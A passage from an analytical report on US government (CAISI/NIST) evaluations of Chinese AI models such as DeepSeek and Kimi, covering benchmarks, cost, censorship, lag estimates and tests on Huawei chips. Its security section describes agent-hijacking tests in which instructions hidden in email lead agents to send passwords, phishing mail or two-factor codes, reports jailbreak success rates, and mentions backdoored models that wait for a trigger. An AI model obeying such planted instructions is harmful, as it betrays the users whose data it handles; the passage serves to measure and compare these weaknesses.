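In this example, GPT-5-mini is 47% cheaper than V3.1 even when both use the same number of tokens. The day before CAISI published, DeepSeek announced a price cut and a newer model. After the cut, DeepSeek is about 21% cheaper than GPT-5-mini. An article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, pointed out that CAISI hadn't tested the newer versions, which cost less than half as much with no loss of performance. CAISI's finding on cost may therefore have been out of date when it appeared.

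MEXC also noted that the comparison used the prices of online services, although users can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines. This requires expensive chips, but a company that already has them may find running the models itself cheaper than paying OpenAI.

NIST's announcement also overstated the finding. It said that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models" but gave a figure for only one. NIST's summary presented American AI as both better and cheaper, but much of the evidence that it was better came from GPT-5, while the evidence that it was cheaper came from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 cost five times as much per token as GPT-5-mini. CAISI dealt with part of this problem in its 2026 evaluation of V4, for which NIST published a rule that excluded any American model that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token.

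### Hijacked agents and willing accomplices

CAISI ran two kinds of security test. One covered agent hijacking, which NIST defines as hiding malicious instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize the day's email, and one message might contain instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions.

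Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Ticong reported that DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

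Hartford argued that open models generally have fewer safeguards, and that CAISI had blamed DeepSeek for a weakness of open models. But gpt-oss is also open, and it resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's tests, so openness can't be the whole explanation. However, the figure of 12 compares DeepSeek only with GPT-5 and Opus 4, which are both closed.

The ratio also depends on which attacks the tester tries. In January 2025 NIST described experiments with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which agents handle email, travel, chat messages and banking. The best standard attack hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, while the testers' new attack worked 81% of the time. A model can look secure because nobody has yet designed an attack for it. By July 2026 CAISI was trying 31 public attacks and using whichever worked best against each model, which is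 closer to what a real attacker would do.

In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and words a harmful request to get around the model's training to refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak and blamed the company's smaller spending on safety training, which seems plausible. The weakness can be fixed, since anyone can train an open-weight model further. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of R1 that, according to Huawei, blocks nearly all common threats.

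The gap between 94% and 8% matters most to a business that offers a public chatbot. It matters less to a skilled criminal, who can download an American or Chinese open-weight model and train it to stop refusing. Hartford's own products show that this is practical.

Chinese testers had also found problems. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from three companies, including two models from DeepSeek. CAICT found serious risks in Chinese models but mostly didn't name them. So American politics can't be the only reason people criticize the safety of Chinese AI, though the anonymous results don't confirm CAISI's figures for DeepSeek. They are also much less useful to customers than NIST's results, which name each product.

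CAISI didn't report finding a backdoor, although it had been instructed in the Action Plan to look into the possibility. Hartford rightly stressed both this and the fact that a model running on a user's own machine doesn't send data to China by itself. But failing to find a backdoor is weak evidence that none exists. Fist had told Congress there was no good way to detect one, citing research in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular date or trigger appeared.

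### Censorship: what the question's language changes

According to Daily Security Review, CAISI tested the models for censorship by asking them 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. CAISI then checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that the CCP promotes. NIST said in its announcement that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did.

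The underlying rates were fairly low. Ticong puts V3.1's rate at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Despite the ratio of four, V3.1 didn't repeat the party's claims on most of these points.

Other tests produced far higher numbers. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) asked five Chinese chatbots about false claims that Beijing promotes, and the chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, counted any such failure, whether or not the chatbot repeated a party claim, so the two results don't contradict each other.

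CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, which rules out the filters on DeepSeek's website as an explanation. Hartford thought that a model trained on Chinese text will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, and later research partly supports this. Fortune (2026) describes a study that put the same political questions to American models in Chinese and in English. Claude Opus's answer in Chinese was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions than its answer in English 88.2% of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84% of the time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had any obvious reason to train its model to do that, so the likely cause is the Chinese text in the training data.

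But the American models in CAISI's test were also trained on Chinese text, and they repeated far fewer party claims than V3.1 did when answering in Chinese. V3.1 must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the mix of its training data or in deliberate training to satisfy Chinese law, which requires AI services to follow the party's line. CAISI's test can't separate these causes.

Hartford also asked why CAISI hadn't tested American models for American bias. The simplest explanation is that the White House had asked only about the CCP. Testing whether a model repeats Beijing's claims is legitimate, and customers may well want to know the result. But it doesn't measure political neutrality, which would require questions on which Washington also has an official line.

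### Adoption: behind, but growing fast

NIST said in its announcement that DeepSeek's models trailed in adoption but were spreading rapidly. Their downloads from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, but R1 came out that month, so the starting point was low. Fist had counted 12 million downloads of DeepSeek's models by April, half as many as Meta's. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That was about 25% more than gpt-oss received in its first month.

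Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company may download a model once and run it for thousands of employees, or download it repeatedly for testing and never deploy it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found over a year later that Chinese open-weight models were widespread in the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It listed cost among the main reasons for their popularity, which suggests that CAISI's finding on cost had not settled the question for buyers. The committee also said that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted.

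### "American AI dominates"

Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful in its report, describing its results as preliminary and its measurements as having known limitations. MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, quoted the report's disclaimer that including certain models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general".

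The disclaimer is oddly strong for a report with so many scores that show one model beating another. Lutnick's statement, by contrast, overstates the results. A one-point lead in general knowledge isn't domination, and CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, so buyers can't use the results to judge French or Canadian models.

Soon after the report came out, Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped it would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, said the report confirmed long-standing warnings and compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids".

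Hartford called the report industrial policy and accused NIST of serving American companies that feared open competition. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the evaluation, which included the figures outsiders needed to argue that DeepSeek was close to the frontier in science and ahead of OpenAI's own open-weight model in most subjects. Hartford disputed few of the measurements and disagreed mainly about what they implied. NIST made that criticism easier by publishing Lutnick's boast in the same announcement as the data, whereas during its face recognition tests it had left such boasting to the companies that won.

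### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. The announcement was short and included no statement from Lutnick. It covered capability, censorship and adoption, but not cost, hijacking or jailbreaking.

CAISI called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but said it still trailed the leading American models and was "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. The table supports the quoted description for general knowledge and software, where Kimi gained about a point. It fits hacking less well, because Kimi scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, although the two tied on Cybench. Kimi also beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks.

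The evaluation changed the understanding of China's AI industry more than it changed the estimate of the gap. In September, CAISI had tested only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, whose success might have been an isolated case. A second Chinese company then overtook DeepSeek within three months of V3.1's release, and CAISI wrote of "growing depth" in China's AI sector.

For censorship, CAISI used a larger set of questions and added Spanish and Arabic. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, about as many as R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Because the question set is larger, these rates can't be compared with September's. They suggest that a test in English alone would miss most of the problem, and that a business using Kimi in Spanish might hardly notice it.

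Despite its quality, Kimi wasn't popular. In its first month, users downloaded it from Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, only a tenth as often as R1 in R1's first month, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss.

Kimi's gap with the frontier varied by subject. It scored one point higher than GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests and 33 points lower on Cybench.

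## Spring 2026: measuring how many months Chinese models are behind

Kimi's mixed results did not show how far behind China was overall. On 1 May 2026 CAISI estimated this gap in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of V4. It combined many test results into one score for each model, compared the scores over time, and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. This is the most developed comparison of a rival's AI that the American government has published.

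### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI compared V4 mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same week, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. It also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. The figures are percentages, except in the last row:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
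| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
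| All | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The hacking benchmark has 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. In each one, the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI ran V4 on only some of them and estimated the rest of its score statistically. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the model sees a few examples of a colored grid changing, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. PUMaC and SMT are student mathematics competitions.

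Two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, were held out. PortBench, the program-translation test, gives partial credit for translations that partly work. CAISI doesn't need human graders because the original program determines the correct output, and it should be able to make new tasks fairly easily from other programs.

V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, but by five to seven on SWE-Bench Verified and the two science tests. Contamination of the public tests would produce this pattern, but task difficulty probably explains at least part of it, because V4 also trailed by 39 points on the hacking challenges, which were not held out.

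V4 is within three points of GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests, but at least 33 points behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A tester who chose benchmarks after seeing this table could have supported almost any conclusion. CAISI avoided this by committing to its benchmarks in advance.

CAISI could still have chosen the tests based on the results it expected. It knew from the 2025 evaluations that Chinese models did relatively badly at hacking and almost as well as American ones on general knowledge, and the new suite has no test of general knowledge. There was a decent reason to leave it out, since the leading models all scored about the same, but including one would probably have made V4 look better. CAISI also didn't point to any public record of its commitment, like the plan NIST published for its 2018 face recognition test.

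### One score for each model

CAISI combined the results using a method inspired by Item Response Theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, which makes it possible to compare students who took exams of different difficulty. CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions.

CAISI chose the simplest version, in which each task has only one parameter, its difficulty:

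chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic function. If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50%. The chance rises toward 100% as ability increases but never reaches it. Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best match the record of which models solved which tasks.

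The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75% chance of success, for example, is odds of 3. The odds equal e^(ability − difficulty). Dividing one model's odds on a task by another's cancels the task's difficulty, so a given lead in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task.

On CAISI's scale, which resembles chess ratings, 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 has 800, a difference of 460. That multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, GPT-5.5's are 12.5, and GPT-5.5's chance is 12.5/13.5, or about 93%. The same lead looks quite different on harder and easier tasks:

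| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The last row shows why the mathematics tests barely separate the models. V4 solves nearly all the problems, so even a much more capable model can score only a few points higher.

The 93% applies to a single task, not to a whole benchmark. V4 scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, yet GPT-5.5 scored only 79%. Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which narrows the gap between average scores. If V4 has a 95% chance of solving each of the easier half of a benchmark's tasks and a 5% chance of solving each of the harder half, it averages 50%. With 12.5 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all the easy tasks but only about 40% of the hard ones, averaging about 70%.

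CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, which would make GPT-5.5's odds 10 to 16 times V4's.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks, but its chart of progress over time uses 16 benchmarks and 35 models. IRT can place two models on the same scale even if they were tested on none of the same tasks, as long as overlapping results from other models link them.

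Suppose an old model, A, solves a typical task on an old benchmark half the time, and a newer model, B, solves it 75% of the time. B's odds are three times A's, so B is 200 points higher. On a new benchmark that was never run on A, B solves a typical task 25% of the time and a still newer model, C, solves it half the time. C's odds are three times B's, so C is 200 points above B and 400 above A. A tester can therefore retire a saturated benchmark and still compare new models with old ones, provided that some models are tested on both the old and new benchmarks.

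C's measured lead over A depends on B's results. If B had seen some of the old tasks in training and would otherwise have solved them only 60% of the time, its lead over A would be about 74 points instead of 200, and C's lead over A would shrink from 400 to 274. Testers can reduce this risk by linking the benchmarks through many models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale. It applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and added a second parameter for how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with ability. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models with three or fewer scores were dropped because they would link too few benchmarks. The paper warns that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since hardly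 any model has done well on them yet. The research organization Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### From points to months

To turn points into months, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date. It used least squares, the usual line-fitting method, to draw one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. For a Chinese model with 800 points, the lag is the time since the American line passed 800.

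A cruder calculation gives about the same answer. CAISI found that V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, eight and a half months before V4. Over those months the American frontier rose by about 460 points, from GPT-5's level to GPT-5.5's, or 54 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4's score equals only about half a month. CAISI's choice of tasks and its method's assumptions are larger sources of uncertainty.

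In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 used rough values from CAISI's chart and noted that the American and Chinese lines rise at about the same rate. Chinese models were improving quickly, but the chart gives little sign that they were catching up.

### Why DeepSeek's tests implied two months

CAISI also looked at DeepSeek's published results, which put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models released roughly two months earlier. CAISI and DeepSeek seem to have reached different conclusions mainly because they chose different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, which both used, DeepSeek reported 90.1% and CAISI measured 90%.

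DeepSeek's list included several kinds of contest programming and mathematics, and V4 is very good at both. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that V4 scored 93.5 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 88.8 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek also published weaker results, including a score of 57.9 on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6. Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* adds that GPT-5.4 beat V4 by 75.1 to 67.9 on Terminal Bench 2.0, which tests agents working at a command line.

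The two-month estimate was CAISI's interpretation, not DeepSeek's claim. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, DeepSeek said V4 reasoned better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From this, DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) considered this broadly consistent with other estimates of a seven-month American lead.

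CAISI's chart of the disagreement exaggerates it somewhat. One half shows the tests DeepSeek reported, and the other shows only the tests in CAISI's suite on which V4 lagged. In the full suite, V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. This selection doesn't affect the eight-month estimate, which used all the results.

### How solid is eight months?

CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. V4 took nine benchmarks, and the one hacking test counts as much as the three mathematics tests combined. A plain average of the nine scores puts V4 about 14 points behind GPT-5.5, while averaging within each domain first puts it 20 points behind. CAISI's choice is reasonable, since otherwise three nearly saturated tests would make up a third of the result, but nobody has shown that hacking and abstract puzzles should each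 count for a fifth. When NIST chose a standard cipher in 2000, it declined to combine each finalist's results into one score for a similar reason.

A more technical problem is that the formula gives each model a single ability score. If Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4, it should have about three times V4's odds of success on every task. Opus 4.6 scored 92% on OTIS-AIME, so if the problems were all equally hard, V4 should have scored about 79%. It scored 97%. With only 30 problems, V4 could have beaten Opus 4.6 by luck, but luck probably doesn't explain why it didn't fall well behind. V4 is better at mathematics than its overall score implies.

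Ho and colleagues found similar exceptions among American models. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than their overall ability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified but lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Still, they found that a single number for overall ability predicted most benchmark scores fairly well. V4's combined score is therefore a useful summary, but a company that wants help with mathematics and an agency worried about hacking shouldn't both rely on the estimate that V4 is eight months behind.

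More private tests would also help. Seven of the nine benchmarks are public, and their scores could be too high if developers trained on them, intentionally or not. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers try harder to raise their public scores. If so, a suite with more private tests would have shown a longer lag.

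The token limits could have put V4 at a disadvantage. CAISI gave every model the same number of weighted tokens, but V4's tokens are cheap, so a buyer with a fixed budget could run it for much longer than GPT-5.5. In British tests, raising the limit on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens did not change which American models V4 resembled, which is some evidence that the limits did not distort the comparison.

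The American line also includes only models the public could use. Anthropic had given its stronger Mythos Preview to selected organizations on 7 April, before V4 came out. V4's lag in points would have been larger if it had been measured against the best model that existed.

### Other estimates

Epoch AI has used its index to compare Chinese and American models since 2023. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which worked with the American institute on the 2024 tests, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the models' lag in hacking. That month Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a much larger model than V4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), measures K3's lag in several ways.

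| Source | Model | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Tests in five domains | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model since January 2026 | ECI | 4 on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short and long hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |
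| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 by trend lines |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6, or 2.9 by trend lines |

Much of the apparent disagreement between Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's estimate comes from the definition of catching up. The best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on the index. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. This generous rule gives a lag of four months. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher gives six.

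Other conversions of the same 8 points give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. The same gap in capability can therefore reasonably be reported as a lag of four months or of more than eight. A government that publishes a lag in months should also publish the gap in points and the conversion rule, as CAISI largely did.

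The choice of index mattered even more for Kimi K3. The Artificial Analysis index, from a company that compares models for buyers, gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. By that index, K3 was less than two months behind. scaling01 preferred the ECI because it accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark. Based on the release dates of the American models that scored just above and just below K3 on the ECI, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

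Commentators' estimates also differed. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". The newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five months, down from six to nine. In hacking, the gap was clearly more than weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network in which K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

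All these estimates are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which is more useful for planning but requires a forecast. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's score around March 2027, 11 months after that model's release, even though K3's backward-looking lag was about half that.

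In hacking, at least, China has moved faster than that forecast. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, compared a Moonshot model released in October with an Anthropic model released in June on three new simulated networks. By release date, the Chinese model was about four months behind. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, when it was four to seven months. Through most of 2025, it had been six to ten months.

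Some newer figures express the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. In October, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead on the LiveBench benchmark at 3%, down from about 9% in May, according to 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The gap may really be narrowing, but these percentages can't be compared with lags in months, because 3% may be six months of progress on one benchmark and a couple of weeks on another. Gaps also tend to shrink as scores approach a benchmark's maximum.

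### V4 was usually cheaper

In September 2025, NIST announced that a comparable American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's. In 2026, however, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met CAISI's published rule on performance and price. It scored 749 to V4's 800, a difference within the margin of error, so the two were comparable. Publishing the result under a heading about V4's lower cost is also evidence of CAISI's independence, because an office that only wanted to promote American products would be unlikely to do that.

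List prices help to explain the change:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Written | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| Read for the first time | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Reread | $0.0145 | $0.075 |

DeepSeek and OpenAI both charged more than twice as much as in 2025 for writing and new reading. But DeepSeek had cut its price for rereading by about four-fifths since V3.1, while OpenAI had tripled its own. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and rereads 3 million would cost $0.91 with V4 and $0.75 with GPT-5.4 mini. If it rereads 10 million, it would cost $1.02 with V4 and $1.28 with GPT-5.4 mini.

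CAISI averaged the cost over tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failures. The omission matters little when two models succeed about equally often, but it would understate the cost of using a cheap model that often fails. The seven benchmarks exclude PortBench, because the cost method couldn't handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini. The cost comparison therefore includes none of CAISI's held-out tasks.

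DeepSeek seems to have cut its prices again soon afterward. In July UK AISI estimated that a hacking run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with V4, compared with at least $1.45 at the prices CAISI used. The same run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

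## 2026: what tests on Chinese chips could and could not show

CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 on Nvidia chips, so the scores don't measure what China can do with the model on its own hardware. That would require running V4 on Chinese chips.

The US government doesn't appear to have published such a test. Most existing results come from Huawei, its customers and Chinese state bodies, with a few from outsiders.

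### One model on two machines

A good test would change the chips and keep everything else the same. The tester would load V4's parameters onto one machine with Huawei's Ascend chips and another with Nvidia chips, then give both the same tasks, scaffold and token limits.

Before timing anything, the tester should check that both machines give equally good answers, because Ascend chips may need a converted copy of the model. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* how engineers from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow rounded R1's parameters to 8-bit whole numbers to run it on Ascend 910 chips. Rounding can make a model's answers worse, and so can faulty software. Yu (2026) found in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* that many of the hardest bugs on Ascend corrupted the model's calculations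 without causing a crash.

Benchmark scores are an imprecise way to look for such errors. Zuo and colleagues ran R1 on 30 competition mathematics problems, 32 times each. It scored 79.0% on Ascend and 78.1% through DeepSeek's own service, a difference that chance could easily produce. Showing that two scores of this size are within half a point of each other could take about 50,000 attempts on each machine. AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1’s Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2*, a guide to a testing tool, aims to match R1's official scores within 0.5%, but one of its two tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three points. Yu recommends comparing the values the model computes at each layer with those from a trusted machine. This should expose an error much sooner, and the benchmarks can then serve as a final check.

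The tasks don't need to be secret. If V4 had memorized some answers in training, it would reproduce them equally well on both machines, so contamination would have little effect on the comparison.

Next, the tester would record how fast each machine generates text, how long users wait for the first token, how much electricity it uses, how often it fails and what each solved task costs. An example with invented figures shows why one number isn't enough. Suppose V4 can solve 60 of 100 software tasks. Thirty of them take 60,000 tokens each, twenty take 150,000 and ten take 320,000. On each of the other 40 tasks, V4 generates 400,000 tokens and stops without a solution, which brings the total to 24 million tokens. Each machine works on 20 tasks at a time, and crashes add 20% to the Ascend machine's running time.

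| Invented figures | Nvidia machine | Ascend machine |
|---|---|---|
| Writing speed on each task | 100 tokens a second | 40 tokens a second |
| Total running time | 3.3 hours | 10 hours |
| Rent | $27 an hour | $7.50 an hour |
| Power | 9 kilowatts | 12 kilowatts |
| Cost per solved task | $1.50 | $1.25 |
| Energy per solved task | 0.5 kilowatt-hours | 2 kilowatt-hours |

Both machines solve the same 60 tasks. The Ascend machine is cheaper per solved task, although it takes three times as long and uses four times the energy. With a time limit on each task, the scores also differ (ignoring crashes):

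| Time limit per task | Solved on Nvidia | Solved on Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 30 |
| 2 hours | 60 | 50 |
| 3 hours | 60 | 60 |

The tester should publish several limits, because the right one depends on the use. A company that runs agents overnight may not care about the difference, but a team defending a network during an attack would care a great deal. More Ascend machines would let the company run more tasks at once but wouldn't make each task much faster.

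Cost is the hardest of these figures to measure fairly. The House Homeland Security Committee found that subsidized computing helps leading Chinese developers offer low prices, so the rent on a Chinese machine may be well below what it costs to build and run. Energy use is easier to measure, but it may matter less in China than in the United States because China has plenty of electricity.

### What Huawei and its customers report

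The most detailed published test of a large model on Ascend chips comes from Huawei itself. The CloudMatrix384 system links 384 Ascend 910 chips so closely that they can work as one large computer. Zuo and colleagues ran R1 on part of it and compared the speeds with figures that others had published for Nvidia chips:

| Tokens per second, per chip | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 in CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
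| Nvidia H100, with the SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800, from DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, from DeepSeek's profiling data | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The Ascend chip generated about 11% fewer tokens than the H100. The paper emphasizes tokens per unit of theoretical peak speed instead, and on that measure Ascend ranked first for generating text, at 1.29 against 1.10 for the H100. This result is good evidence about Huawei's software and the links between its chips. The measure matters less to a buyer, who wants to know how much work a machine does, because a chip with a low peak speed can still score well. The abstract's figure of 6,688 tokens a second for reading prompts is a projection for a perfectly balanced workload.

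The paper shows how a chip's total output depends on the speed each user gets, so a seller could truthfully quote very different figures for the same chip. Each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second when it served 96 requests at about 20 tokens a second each. When the engineers required about 67 tokens a second for each request, the chip could serve only eight, and its total output fell by 72%, to 538 tokens a second.

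R1 was about as accurate on Ascend as on DeepSeek's own service across 16 benchmarks. The largest gap was about two points, in Ascend's favor. The main comparison leaves out energy, but SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that CloudMatrix384 used about 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's rival system.

These results also provide little evidence about Chinese manufacturing. They imply a peak speed of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, close to that of the 910C, a chip in which TechInsights found Taiwanese silicon.

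More Chinese chipmakers had joined Huawei in supporting DeepSeek's models by the time V4 came out in April 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists four Chinese chip vendors, including Moore Threads, that supported the model on its release day. China Daily reported that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had the smaller version, V4 Flash, running on more than eight types of chip. Chen's *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported a new SenseTime model at its launch in November. Release-day support shows that a model runs on a chip, but not that it runs fast or keeps running for a week.

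DeepSeek offered better evidence on 1 December, when it published the software it uses to serve customers on Ascend chips. 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) reprints the announcement. DeepSeek called V4.1 Flash's performance on Huawei's Ascend 950DT world-class. The model typically began its answer in 277 milliseconds and then wrote 138 tokens a second, even though requests averaged about 98,000 tokens.

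The 277-millisecond figure depends heavily on caching. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) adds that the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of the text it received, so a typical request contained fewer than 3,000 new tokens. Each chip could read 26,030 new tokens a second, or 929,600 if stored text is counted. Caching is legitimate, but a tester comparing two chips has to give both the same share of stored text, or the comparison will mostly measure the cache. 凤凰网's headline also gives 138 tokens a second as the output of one card, while DeepSeek reports it as the speed of one user's stream.

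DeepSeek and Huawei both gain from a good result, and the announcement contains no Nvidia figures. Still, the system was serving many real customers, and anyone with the same hardware can run the published code.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, made a bolder comparison between its M4 model on the Ascend 950DT and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. 新华网's *国产大模型与自主算力基座加速适配* (2026) reports that M4 had three times the throughput, although the Ascend chip had only 13% of the GB300's computing power and half its memory. But these are different models, and M4 may simply need less computation. A useful test would have run M4 on both chips.

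### What outsiders found

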